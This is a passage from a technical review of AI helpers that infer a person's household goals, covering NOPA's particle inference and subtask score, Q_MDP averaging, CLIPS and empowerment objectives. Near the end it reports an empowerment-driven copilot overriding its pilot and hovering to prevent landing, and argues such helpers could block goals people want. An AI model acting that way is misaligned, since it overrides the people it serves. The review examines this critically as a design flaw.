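Language models have since made it easier to propose goals outside a prepared list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use one to propose goals for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The language model gets the same request many times in parallel, and the program groups answers that mean the same thing. It decides when it has enough from an estimate of coverage, the chance that another proposal would repeat a goal it already has:

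coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (all proposals so far).

The program stops when coverage reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once. Forty proposals would be enough if two goals came up only once. If six of NOPA's twenty draws were goals that came up only once, coverage would be 0.70, leaving a 30 percent chance that the next draw would be a new goal.

High coverage shows only that the program has already collected most of the goals the language model is likely to propose, and the person may want something else. Fu and colleagues handle this by comparing the person's joystick movement with the movement that each goal calls for. If the person is steering away from all of the goals, the arm stops helping, and the failed goals inform the next round of proposals. They also cap each goal's probability at 0.95 so that another goal's probability can rise again quickly.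 Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks, and eleven preferred it to plain joystick control and two other kinds of assistance. The participants finished tasks about as often and as fast as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering.

A household helper that only watches would need a similar test for actions that fit none of its goals. Conversation is another way to find goals the helper hasn't considered. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, let a language model add, revise and remove goals as a user talks, so "buy cake ingredients" can become a dairy-free vanilla cake for twelve. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, infer a cook's goal from both speech and actions. Both methods depend on the person saying something.

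### Twenty samples for 661 goals

In its 2020 tests, sequential inverse plan search used ten particles for every possible goal. The same ratio in Online Watch-And-Help would require 6,610 particles, and planning for all of them at 0.05 seconds per plan would take about five and a half minutes. NOPA uses one particle for every 33 goals, so it relies on the network to place its particles near the right goal.

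Even with a good network, the particles can miss plausible goals. Suppose the network has correctly narrowed the chore to the 12 table settings and rates them all equally. The chance that twenty draws miss any particular setting is (11/12)²⁰, or about 0.18, so on average they miss about two of the twelve. A goal that the network gives a probability of 0.05 is missing from 36 percent of sets of twenty draws.

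The helper only needs the probabilities of placements, though, and many goals share placements. Half of the 12 settings put a fork on the kitchen table, so twenty draws are very likely to include several of them. For a placement with a true probability of 0.5, the typical error from twenty draws is about 0.11, whether there are 12 possible goals or 661. Twenty draws are therefore enough to tell a likely placement from an unlikely one, but not to tell 0.80 from 0.87, the threshold for putting down the fork. With only five surviving draws, the typical error doubles to about 0.22.

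Small samples also make hard rejection more likely to eliminate the true goal. Suppose 30 percent of the planner's plans for that goal contain what the person just did. If the goal has six particles with separate plans, there is a 12 percent chance that all six are rejected. If it has only one particle, the chance is 70 percent.

Results from the word game suggest that more frequent redraws would help NOPA more than a larger set of particles, although nobody has tested this in the household task, and each redraw adds another second of planning. In the game, which had between 145 and 807 possible words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured the average probability that their program gave to the true word. It was 0.15 with two particles, 0.18 with ten, and still 0.18 with fifty. The program proposed new words at every step, so a word it missed could enter at the next one. NOPA can go 15 steps without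 a new proposal.

### Predicting the person with the person's own planner

The planner that predicts the person's next 15 steps is the same program that simulates the person in most of the experiments. The helper therefore has a nearly perfect model of how the person behaves and lacks only the goal. Hard rejection benefits most from this, because the planner's predictions for the true goal will usually match what the simulated person does. But real people may fetch the plates in a different order, take a longer route or stop to answer the phone.

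The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Puig and colleagues found no significant difference in NOPA's speedup when ten human players replaced the program, though a test that small could miss a moderate loss. In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on behaviour that its own planner had not produced. In a block-stacking game with five possible words, its top guess three quarters of the way through was right 87 percent of the time when its own planner produced the behaviour and 73 percent of the time with real people. Accuracy fell to 43 percent with a planner that used a cruder estimate of the remaining distance. In the maze, the method did slightly better with people (79 percent) than with its own planner (73 percent).

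Softer weighting doesn't fix a wrong model of the person, and *AssistanceZero* (2025), a study of assistants in a block-building game, gives some evidence of this. It trained assistants with eight different models of a human player and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximising players did worst, which the study attributes to treating people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. The best assistants were trained with models that combine planning with imitation of human play.

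*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the fixed planner. A language model writes short programs that could explain a person's observed behaviour, such as one for carrying toys to chairs. Each program predicts one action at each step. That action gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. This is a softened version of NOPA's test. With ε = 0.1 and 167 possible commands, one mismatch divides a program's odds by about 1,500 relative to a rival that predicted the action. The loss is cancelled if the rival later mispredicts an action that the program gets right.

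Jha and colleagues tested the method in a household simulator and a grid world, where it predicted actions up to 50 percent more accurately than the alternatives. In the grid world, it predicted human players' actions about as well as other people did. However, the household tests used a program's behaviour instead of a person's, and the method predicted actions without helping anyone. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for making strong assumptions about human behaviour or requiring heavy computation. Their 2026 helper replaces NOPA's proposals and rejection test with a trained language model but keeps NOPA's planner for choosing how to help.

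## Scoring each possible subtask by its expected benefit

At each step, NOPA scores every subtask and takes the first action of the highest-scoring one. The score, measured in steps, rises with the time the helper may save the person and falls with the helper's own effort and the disorder it leaves behind. The planner considers one subtask at a time because finding the best complete plan at every step would take too long.

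### What goes into the score

The planner considers every placement in the particles' final goals and every intermediate placement in their predicted plans, such as a fork in the person's hand. The intermediate placements let the helper hand something over. The planner also considers every object's placement when the chore began, so the helper can put an object back.

For each candidate e, Puig and colleagues calculate

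score(e) = w_r · p(e) · max(L_person(e) − L_helper(e), 0) − w_c · L_helper(e) − w_m · (added change to the home).

Here p(e) is the share of particles that contain e in either the plan or the final goal. L_person(e) estimates how many steps the person would take to bring e about, and L_helper(e) is the length of the helper's plan for doing so, found by tree search. The difference is how much sooner e happens with help. If the person would finish first, the benefit is zero.

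The middle term is a penalty for the steps the helper takes. The last term is a penalty for how much the home differs from its state at the start of the chore, so taking a plate out of its cupboard lowers the score and returning it raises the score.

The paper sets w_r and w_c to 1 and lists a third weight, w_d, as 5. The formula has no w_d, so w_d is presumably w_m, and the calculations below assume this. With these weights, each step the helper takes cancels the benefit of saving the person one step, and each unit of change lowers the score as much as five of the helper's steps. The paper defines change only as the difference between two states, so "one unit" here means one object out of place.

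### How long the person would take

Each particle's plan covers the next 15 steps. If e occurs in a plan, the planner records the first step at which it occurs. If e is only in a particle's final goal, the planner estimates that the person would need 100 steps. L_person(e) is the smallest of these numbers across particles, so it is either at most 15 or exactly 100. A plate that the person would put down at step 16 therefore counts as 85 steps further off than one at step 15.

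Using the smallest number gives a single particle a lot of influence. Suppose 12 of 20 particles include a second plate on the kitchen table, none of their plans gets that far in 15 steps, and the helper could do it in 12. The score is

0.6 × (100 − 12) − 12 − 5 = 35.8.

Now suppose one of those twelve plans happens to fetch the plates before the forks, and places the second plate at step 14. L_person drops to 14, and the score becomes

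0.6 × (14 − 12) − 12 − 5 = −15.8.

A single plan out of twenty has made a very attractive subtask score worse than doing nothing. If the planner calculated the time saved for each particle separately and averaged the results, the score would fall only to 31.5. The published rule keeps the helper from duplicating what the person may be about to do, but one unusual plan can make the helper drop a good subtask.

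The score also overstates how much help a distant placement gives, because it measures how much earlier the plate reaches the table, which can be far more than the work the person is spared. If fetching the plate is a 16-step trip for the person, the helper can shorten the chore by about 16 steps, yet the score counts 88 before multiplying by the probability. A hundred steps is also longer than many whole chores, since players working alone averaged about 70 steps in the four that Zhang and colleagues timed. The high value is still useful because it sends the helper to the parts of the chore that the person will get to last, where the two are unlikely to reach for the same object.

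### One choice in the plate scene

In the earlier example, twelve particles remained after the person carried a plate past the dishwasher. The step counts below are invented, and each subtask adds one unit of change.

| Subtask | Particles | L_person | L_helper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plate on the kitchen table | 7 of 12 | 3 | 10 | 0 − 10 − 5 = −15 |
| Second plate on the kitchen table | 5 of 12 | 100 | 14 | 35.8 − 14 − 5 = 16.8 |
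| Second plate on the coffee table | 2 of 12 | 100 | 22 | 13 − 22 − 5 = −14 |
| Fork in the person's hand | 10 of 12 | 13 | 3 | 8.3 − 3 − 5 = 0.3 |
| Nothing | | | | 0 |

The helper goes to get the second plate, although the probability that the person wants it on the kitchen table is only 0.42. Handing over a fork is useful in ten of the twelve particles, but it is only slightly better than doing nothing.

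This result depends on the assumed 100 steps. With 50 steps instead, the second plate scores 15 − 14 − 5 = −4, and the helper hands over the fork, even though its belief is the same. In this example, the helper chooses the fork whenever the assumed number is below about 60.

Puig and colleagues say their helper delivers an object to the person when it is unsure of the destination, but the formula supports this only in some situations. An object in the person's hand is never part of a final goal, so it can enter the score only through a 15-step plan. Its benefit therefore can't exceed 14 steps, while a final placement can be worth up to 99. As a result, handing over an object tends to score highest when the person is about to need it anyway. In one published example, the helper gives an apple to a person standing right next to the fridge.

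### The break-even probability

A subtask is worth starting when it scores more than zero. If the helper would be faster than the person, that means

w_r · p · (L_person − L_helper) > w_c · L_helper + w_m · change,

and dividing by the time saved gives the break-even probability:

p > (w_c · L_helper + w_m · change) / (w_r · (L_person − L_helper)).

For example, a person might need 100 steps to reach a distant placement that the helper could reach in 12. With the published weights and one unit of change, the break-even probability is (12 + 5) / 88 = 0.19, so four particles out of twenty are enough. The helper will set off with a plate even if there is only a 20% chance that the person wants it there, provided that no other subtask scores higher.

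For a near placement, which the person would reach in 15 steps and the helper in 4, the required share of particles is (4 + 5) / 11 = 0.82, or at least 17 of the 20.

With these weights, even a subtask that is certain (p = 1) is worth doing only if L_person > 2 · L_helper + 5. If the subtask occurs in one of the 15-step plans, the helper takes it on only if it needs four steps or fewer. If the subtask lies outside those plans, the helper accepts up to 47 steps.

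Changing the constants moves both thresholds a long way:

| Constants | Distant placement (helper needs 12 steps) | Near placement (15 and 4 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.19, or 4 of 20 particles | 0.82, or 17 of 20 |
| No charge for change (w_m = 0) | 0.14, or 3 of 20 | 0.36, or 8 of 20 |
| No charge for the helper's steps (w_c = 0) | 0.06, or 2 of 20 | 0.45, or 10 of 20 |
| Triple charge for the helper's steps (w_c = 3) | 0.47, or 10 of 20 | Never |
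| 50 steps assumed for distant placements | 0.45, or 9 of 20 | 0.82, or 17 of 20 |
| 30 steps assumed for distant placements | 0.94, or 19 of 20 | 0.82, or 17 of 20 |

The constants set how cautious the helper is. The particles supply the probabilities, and the designer decides in advance how probable a subtask must be for the helper to act on it. A designer who cared only about speedup, which ignores the helper's effort, might lower w_c. Some penalty for effort is still useful, because a helper that walks to the far end of the apartment can't do anything else on the way.

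Unlike the threshold in the earlier fork example, NOPA's formula doesn't count the steps that a wrong placement adds for the person. It subtracts five points for a plate on the wrong table, whether the person can ignore the plate or has to carry it across the apartment, and it would subtract the same five for salmon on a hot stove.

The threshold falls as the helper gets closer to finishing. After the helper has covered 8 of the 12 steps, the distant placement needs a probability of only 9/96 = 0.09. If a plate in the helper's hand already counts as one object out of place, putting it on the table adds no further change, and the threshold drops to 4/96 = 0.04, so one particle in twenty is enough to keep the helper going. The lower threshold is reasonable considering only the remaining work, and it reduces the switching back and forth between tables that occurs when a helper follows its top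 guess. But the helper also needs far less evidence to complete a wrong delivery than to begin one.

### Waiting and putting things back

The algorithm has no separate rule for waiting, because keeping an object where it started also counts as a subtask. If a fork is still in its drawer, "achieving" that placement takes no steps, changes nothing and saves the person no time, so it scores zero. If every other subtask scores below zero, the algorithm chooses this one and the helper stands still.

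Puig and colleagues trace a run in which the person is setting the kitchen table for three. The helper stays idle until the person picks up a fork at step 8. At step 9 it first moves, towards a plate, which any table setting needs.

Waiting scores zero even when the person's next step is likely to reveal their goal, because the formula leaves out what the helper could learn by watching. The helper therefore waits only when no subtask scores above zero.

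The formula for returning an object is just as simple. The algorithm gives every placement from the initial state a probability of 1 and an L_person of zero, so the benefit term is always zero. If putting the object back removes one unit of change, then

score = 5 − L_helper.

In another published example, the person puts a fork on the table. The helper infers that the person needs no more forks and returns the extra one it is carrying to the drawer. Returning the fork scores 2 if the drawer is three steps away, which is better than standing still. If the drawer is nine steps away, the score is −4 and the helper keeps holding the fork.

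Returning one object scores at most 4, so the helper makes almost any promising delivery first. It tidies up when it has little else to do, but may not have time because the episode ends as soon as the person's goal is complete. The same scoring applies to a plate it has already put on the wrong table, so it leaves the plate there unless the cupboard is within four steps.

These distances depend on how the program counts changes. If a moved plate counts twice, once for being missing from the cupboard and once for being on the table, returning it is worthwhile from up to nine steps away. The distant delivery would then need more than 0.25 instead of 0.19, and the nearby delivery would never be worth starting.

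### Tests against other helpers

Puig and colleagues presented their results at a robotics conference in London in 2023. They ran each helper three times on the benchmark's 100 test episodes, with the planning program acting as the person. Every method that used several goals sampled 20 goals.

The helper that knew the goal used the planner from the 2021 study and reached an average speedup of 1.29. An even split of the work would give a speedup of 1. The average can be higher because two agents in different rooms avoid walks that one agent would have to make, and probably also because averaging ratios favours the episodes with the largest gains. The paper calls 1.29 an upper bound, but it applies only to helpers using the 2021 planner, which plans only for final placements and never for handing something over.

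The paper's text gives an exact speedup only for this known-goal helper. NOPA had the highest speedup of the helpers that had to infer the goal.

| Helper | How it chooses what to do | Result compared with NOPA |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable goal | Plans for the network's top goal, chosen afresh at every step | Lower speedup, with a wider gap when the network had little training |
| Action vote | Makes a plan for each of NOPA's particles and takes the most common first action | Lower speedup |
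| Empowerment | Draws twenty goals uniformly at every step and picks the most common intermediate placement | Low speedup |
| Random goal | Draws one goal at the start and keeps it | Lower speedup |
| NOPA with uniform proposals | Draws candidate goals without the network | Much less accurate goal inference |
| NOPA without inverse planning | Never rejects a candidate that conflicts with the person's actions | Significantly lower speedup |
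| NOPA without the return term | Sets w_m to zero | Slightly lower speedup, 11.2 percent more unnecessary changes |

Puig and colleagues take the comparison with the most-probable-goal helper as evidence that using several goals improves help. But that helper also lacks NOPA's rejection test and subtask score, so any of the three differences could account for the gap in performance.

The action vote is a better test of the score because it uses the same particles and changes only what the helper does with them. Voting can split support for one subtask between different actions. Suppose 12 of 20 particles include a plate on the kitchen table, but six of the helper's plans start towards a plate in the cupboard and six towards a plate in the fridge. If the other eight plans all start towards a glass for the dishwasher, the glass wins by eight votes to six, whereas the score counts all 12 particles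 in favour of the plate. The vote also ignores how much time each action saves, and it has no option of standing still with a value of zero, so the helper sets off even when every candidate goal is a weak guess.

The empowerment helper ignores what the person does. It is a simple version of the idea that a helper should keep as many goals as possible within the person's reach. Puig and colleagues concluded from its low speedup that effective help requires inferring the goal. But the goal list may have made the test harder for this helper, because 630 of the 661 goals are to load the dishwasher or the fridge. If every goal is equally likely, about 19 of the 20 draws will be one of those two chores, and the most common subtask will usually belong to one of them even when the person is setting a table.

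NOPA with uniform proposals has a similar problem. About 69 percent of its sets of twenty draws would contain none of the 12 table settings. Inverse planning can then reject the wrong goals, but it can't keep the right one until a later draw includes it.

Setting w_m to zero stops the helper from returning objects and also makes it more willing to start, since the near placement in the earlier table then needs 8 particles instead of 17. The extra 11.2 percent of unnecessary changes may come from objects the helper never put back, objects it shouldn't have moved, or both. Speedup hardly changed, which is weak evidence that a fairly large shift in caution makes little difference to speed in this benchmark. The paper reports no tests with other values of w_r, w_c or the assumed 100 steps, so readers can't tell from it whether the published settings are good.

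### Accuracy of the guesses

Puig and colleagues also measured how well each method inferred the goal as the chore went on. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the person is setting the kitchen table for two, with a plate, a fork and a wine glass each. A helper that guesses three place settings gets six of its nine placements right and misses none, so its precision is 0.67, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. A helper that guesses two place settings at the coffee table has an F1 of zero, even though it would fetch all the right objects.

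NOPA had the highest F1 in the early part of the chores, when a correct guess leaves the most work to help with. Without inverse planning, the guesses took much longer to become accurate. The difference is clearest in the episode with the table for three, which Puig and colleagues plot separately. One chosen episode can only illustrate the pattern, but they explain that the averages make the difference look smaller because each episode's time runs on a different scale.

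The action vote used the same inference as NOPA but gave less help, so accurate guesses alone weren't enough to match NOPA. A good score also isn't enough without accurate guesses. With the same planner, the small language model that Zhang and colleagues used gave an average speedup of 2.3 percent before its special training and 19.1 percent after, over 16 test episodes.

The formula may also explain why the trained model helped less when it proposed only one goal. With a single candidate, p(e) is 1 for every placement in that goal, so every placement passes automatically, whether it is a distant delivery that should need four of twenty particles or a near one that should need seventeen.

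### The trial with ten people

In 2023 Puig and colleagues also had ten people take the person's role in ten of the test episodes. They were 32 years old on average and had not used the system before. In each of 40 trials, a participant did the chore alone or with one of three helpers: NOPA, the most-probable-goal helper or the random-goal helper. Participants didn't know which helper they had.

The three helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the planning program. A random order would match one time in six. The 2021 trial also compared three helpers, and their order matched too, so together the studies give fair evidence that the program can show which of several helpers is better.

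The size of the benefit is harder to judge. Puig and colleagues compared NOPA's speedup when helping people with its speedup when helping the program, on the same ten episodes, and found no significant difference (t(9) = 0.87, p = 0.40). Here p is not the probability of a goal but the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two speedups were really equal.

That doesn't show that the speedups are equal. The t value is the average difference divided by its standard error, and with ten pairs a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors to each side of that average. The interval therefore runs from 3.6 times the observed difference in the same direction to 1.6 times it in the opposite direction. If NOPA's speedup had been 0.10 lower with people, for example, the data would be compatible with anything from a true loss of 0.36 to a true gain of 0.16.

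If the true average difference were half the typical spread between episodes, a test with ten pairs would detect it only about 29 percent of the time.

Differences between individual players also add noise. Forty trials spread evenly over ten episodes and four conditions leave one trial for each combination. If a chore takes 45 steps with the helper, the speedup is 0.56 if the person working alone took 70 steps, but 0.33 if they took 60.

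Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in their 2026 trial. Their small trained model gave twelve players an average speedup of 19.7 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for Google's Gemini-3-Flash. The difference was not significant (p = 0.24), and they describe the two as comparable. Based on their averages for the four chores, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 11 percentage points in favour of the small model to about 19 in favour of Gemini.

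Puig concludes in *Thesis Defense*, the announcement of a doctoral defence at MIT, that tests with simulated people indicate how well a helper assists real ones. The matching rankings support this for choosing between helpers. To support it for the size of the speedup, researchers would have to decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, then run enough episodes for the whole interval to fall within that margin. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of episodes, so making it a third as wide would take about ninety episodes instead of ten.

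## Subtasks that serve several goals at once

When nearly all of NOPA's particles (its guesses about the person's goal) include the same subtask, the helper can do that subtask without settling on a goal. How much the subtask helps depends on why the goals share it.

### Where goals overlap

Goals often overlap because a small version of a chore is part of a larger one. A person setting three places has to put out a first plate, and so does a person setting one. The overlap shrinks with each further plate, and it shrinks faster for some chores than for others. These are the counts in Online Watch-And-Help:

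| The goal includes | Table settings (12) | Dishwasher loads (315) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one plate | 12, or 100% | 205, or 65% |
| At least two plates | 8, or 67% | 125, or 40% |
| Three or more plates | 4, or 33% | 70, or 22% |

If the helper knows only which chore it is helping with, and every goal within that chore is equally likely, fetching a first plate is always right when setting the table but wrong about a third of the time when loading the dishwasher.

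Other goals need the same object in different places, and handing it to the person serves them all.

A move can also be robust without completing any part of a goal, if it keeps every plausible goal possible. If the salmon may belong in the fridge or on the stove, the helper can put it in the fridge, because it can still go on the stove later. Unlocking a door that leads to two rooms is another example.

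The most robust subtask isn't always the best one. Opening a cupboard for the person may save one step under all twelve table settings. Bringing a second plate may save 10 steps under eight of them and add 4 under the other four, because somebody has to put the plate back. Its average saving is

(8/12) × 10 − (4/12) × 4 = 5.3 steps,

so the helper should bring the plate.

The same problem comes up for robots that work alone. In *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) had a robot arm set a dinner table using a belief over several descriptions of the task. The true description was the fourth most likely, so a robot following its top guess would have used the wrong one. The robot scored 1 for satisfying every description in its belief and −1 for satisfying none. In a smaller example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot can place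 a fork, a bowl and a plate, and gives two descriptions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The behaviour that best fits this belief is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone.

### Averaging the cost of finishing

A helper can weigh robustness against savings by estimating how long the whole chore would still take. For each action a and each goal g, let Q_g(s, a) be the number of steps left if the helper takes a now and then does whatever is best for g. The helper picks the action with the smallest average,

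Σ b(g) · Q_g(s, a).

Researchers call this rule Q_MDP, or hindsight optimization. The robot arm in the 2017 joystick study used it to push towards three objects at once.

Suppose the helper is holding two plates and believes there is a 60% chance that the person is setting the kitchen table and a 40% chance that they are setting the coffee table. The step counts are invented.

| Helper's action | Steps left if kitchen table | Steps left if coffee table | Average |
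|---|---|---|---|
| Put the plates on the kitchen table | 20 | 44 | 29.6 |
| Put the plates on the coffee table | 44 | 20 | 34.4 |
| Hand the plates to the person | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Handing over the plates takes the fewest steps on average, even though each goal has a faster action. It remains the best choice unless one of the tables has a probability above 0.79. A helper that commits to the likelier table needs 29.6 steps on average. A helper that picks a table at random according to its belief needs 0.6 × 29.6 + 0.4 × 34.4 = 31.5.

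The 44 steps include carrying the plates back from the wrong table. NOPA's score doesn't count those steps, so Q_MDP accounts better for mistakes that take work to undo. But Q_MDP requires an estimate for every action under every goal.

Q_MDP is still too optimistic. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* explains that it assumes all doubt about the goal disappears at the next step, so its average is a lower bound on the true cost. For the same reason, it gives no extra value to actions that would reveal the goal. If the helper takes one step towards the wrong table, the calculation counts two steps, one out and one back. If the doubt lasts for ten steps, the same mistake can add twenty.

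### Averaging compared with drawing one goal

The best test of this rule is in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). Its helper, CLIPS, gets more evidence than the helpers described so far because the person also gives short, ambiguous instructions, such as "Could you get the forks and knives?" A language model estimates how likely each instruction would be under each candidate plan, and CLIPS combines this estimate with evidence from the person's actions. CLIPS does not treat its own actions as evidence, because it might then infer from having stood still that the person's goal needs no help.

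The study used 25 VirtualHome problems with 6 to 12 possible goals each, and 30 puzzles in which the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors. In the puzzles, the helper can fetch keys and open doors but can't pick up gems. Because there were so few goals, CLIPS could keep a probability for each one instead of using particles.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared Q_MDP with a helper that draws one goal from the same belief and follows the best plan for it. In the main comparison, the belief stayed fixed after the person's last instruction.

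| | VirtualHome | Doors and keys |
|---|---|---|
| Plan length when drawing a goal (Q_MDP = 1) | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| Cost to the person when drawing a goal (Q_MDP = 1) | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| Precision of the help, Q_MDP | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Precision of the help, drawing a goal | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Recall of the help, Q_MDP | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Recall of the help, drawing a goal | 0.65 | 0.91 |

In VirtualHome, the Q_MDP helper brought everything the person needed and a few things they didn't. The helper that drew a goal missed about a third of what they needed. This gap is probably larger than in the puzzles because some household goals contain others. The person may want one to four plates, either by themselves, with cutlery, or with cutlery and bowls. A helper that draws the goal with one plate stops after bringing one, even when it believes the person very likely wants a second.

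In one puzzle, the person asks the helper to unlock a red door, and there are two. CLIPS gives the blue gem a higher probability of being the person's goal than the green one. Door 2 is on the quickest route to the blue gem, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 is safer because it leads to both gems. The Q_MDP helper opens Door 3, while the helper that samples a goal opens Door 2 in 66 percent of cases.

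Averaging favours the safe door because an unreachable goal counts as many extra steps. If Door 2 saved 4 steps on the way to the blue gem and losing the green gem counted as 100 extra steps, the helper would choose Door 3 whenever the probability that the green gem was the goal exceeded 4/104, or about 0.04. The designer chooses the penalty for an unreachable goal, which, like the constants in NOPA's score, partly determines how cautious the helper is.

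Averaging over the possible goals did worse than sampling one in the one puzzle where CLIPS inferred the wrong gem as the goal, after the person took an inefficient route. The Q_MDP helper, which averages, confidently did the wrong thing, while the sampling helper sometimes drew the right goal.

The same weakness appears when the helper gets no instructions, which is the usual situation in Online Watch-And-Help. In the puzzles, a helper that saw only the person's actions gave the true gem an average probability of 0.31, barely better than the 0.25 of a blind guess. Its plans were 1.68 times as long as the full CLIPS helper's when it averaged over its belief (Q_MDP) and 1.58 times as long when it drew a single goal from that belief, a difference well within the margin of error. In VirtualHome, where actions alone were more informative, averaging still gave shorter plans, with a ratio of 1.30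 against 1.61. Averaging over the belief therefore seems to help only if the belief is better than a guess.

Letting the helper update its belief while it worked made up for most of the effect of not having instructions. When it saw only the person's actions, updating cut the relative plan length under Q_MDP from 1.68 to 1.15 in the puzzles and from 1.30 to 1.03 in VirtualHome. The full CLIPS helper made no wrong choices in the puzzles when it could update.

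In VirtualHome, however, updating led to one livelock, in which the helper and the simulated person both kept acting but never finished. This failure appears to explain why the full helper's plans became 12 percent longer on average. If the other 24 plans stayed the same length, the failed one became four times as long. A human player in place of the simulated person might have broken the loop.

### Helping without a goal

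All of these methods need a set of candidate goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, dropped it and trained helpers to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the person's next T actions and the state that results. When nothing is left to chance, this reduces to

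empowerment = log₂(number of different states the person can reach in T steps).

A person on an open floor who can stay put or step in four directions can reach five squares in one step, so their empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. In a corner they can reach three squares, which gives 1.6 bits. If boxes block every way out, they can only stay where they are, and their empowerment is zero.

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that controls four doors. The person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers the person's goal guesses B by mistake and opens only that door. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C. The person also keeps more control, because the robot doesn't decide where they should go.

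They tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the helper can move the blocks but can't see the goal. These are the results over 100 trials with the person trapped in the centre of the grid:

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
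| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal with every square as a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The helpers that inferred goals failed when they moved a block onto the square the person wanted. The person then stopped next to the block, so the helper got no more evidence and nothing changed for the rest of the trial. The empowerment helper avoided this but took almost twice as long as a helper with a short, correct list of possible goals.

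The comparison slightly understates what goal inference can do, because a person standing idle beside a block gives a clue about where they want to go, and the inference method in the test couldn't use it. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, since a helper that switched to empowerment when the person stood idle would move the block away.

In a second test, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot that was not given the location of the landing site. As a rough substitute for empowerment, the copilot was rewarded for the spread of positions the craft reached in ten random simulations. People landed successfully 33 percent of the time with this reward and 17 percent without it, mainly because the reward led the copilot to keep the craft steady. When the reward had too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which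 prevented landing.

A helper that values keeping options open has a reason to stop a craft from landing, because a craft on the ground has fewer places to go than one in the air. Many chores also remove options. Once the salmon is cooked, the person can no longer put it away raw, so the helper has a reason to prevent the cooking even if that was the person's goal.

Empowerment faces a further difficulty in homes, where the simple empowerment helper that Puig and colleagues tested in 2023 gave little speedup. The person in Online Watch-And-Help can already reach all 661 goals alone, so a helper can only save them time. Empowerment measured over a short horizon does reward some time-saving, because a plate within arm's reach gives the person more options in the next few steps. But an apple or a remote control does too, so the measure alone gives the helper no reason to bring the plate first.

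### Attempts to repair empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the largest influence the person could have with the influence they have when acting as they normally do, a measure called effective empowerment. States the person never tries to reach then add nothing to the measure. A neural network learns to estimate it from experience, so the helper doesn't have to simulate large numbers of random futures.

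They also proved that effective empowerment guarantees a certain level of success:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/2.718) × average reward the person obtains,

where β is the person's rationality, as in the Boltzmann formula. The proof assumes that the helper looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last assumption is unrealistic for a home, where far more people want a fork on the table than in the bathtub.

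Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitates human play taking the person's place. The numbers are game scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring rewards | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

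Effective empowerment did best in every layout, but the other trained helpers were weak baselines, since AvE never beat a helper that acted at random. Scores were 21 to 40 percent higher with effective empowerment than with the random helper.

In one run, the helper waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead, as it was designed to. A helper that minimised the time to the next dish might have finished filling the second pot instead.

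The objection that completing a goal can reduce a person's options still applies. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. A helper that tried to preserve those choices would work against the family.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proved that maximising empowerment in its original form can leave a person unable to reach any goal. In its example, the person has four possible goals and three steps. One helper blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other helper freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. This allows only 13 histories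 (one of four goals at one of three steps, or no goal), or 3.7 bits. Maximising empowerment therefore favours the first helper.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem, because a person who has no use for the switches never flips them. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also proved that measures of information can't distinguish a helpful arrangement from a scrambled one. Suppose a helper moves every plate the person puts on the kitchen table to the coffee table, and vice versa. The person's actions still determine where the plates end up, so their measured influence is unchanged, even though every plate ends up on the wrong table.

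A possible remedy is to measure whether people can reach their goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a robot that does this for many possible and changing goals, then combines the results across people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write such a measure for one person as

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Here C(g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they tried, discounted for delay, and ζ sets how much weight a few easy goals get relative to many moderately easy ones. The helper with the switches now scores minus infinity, and the useful helper scores log₂ 4 = 2.

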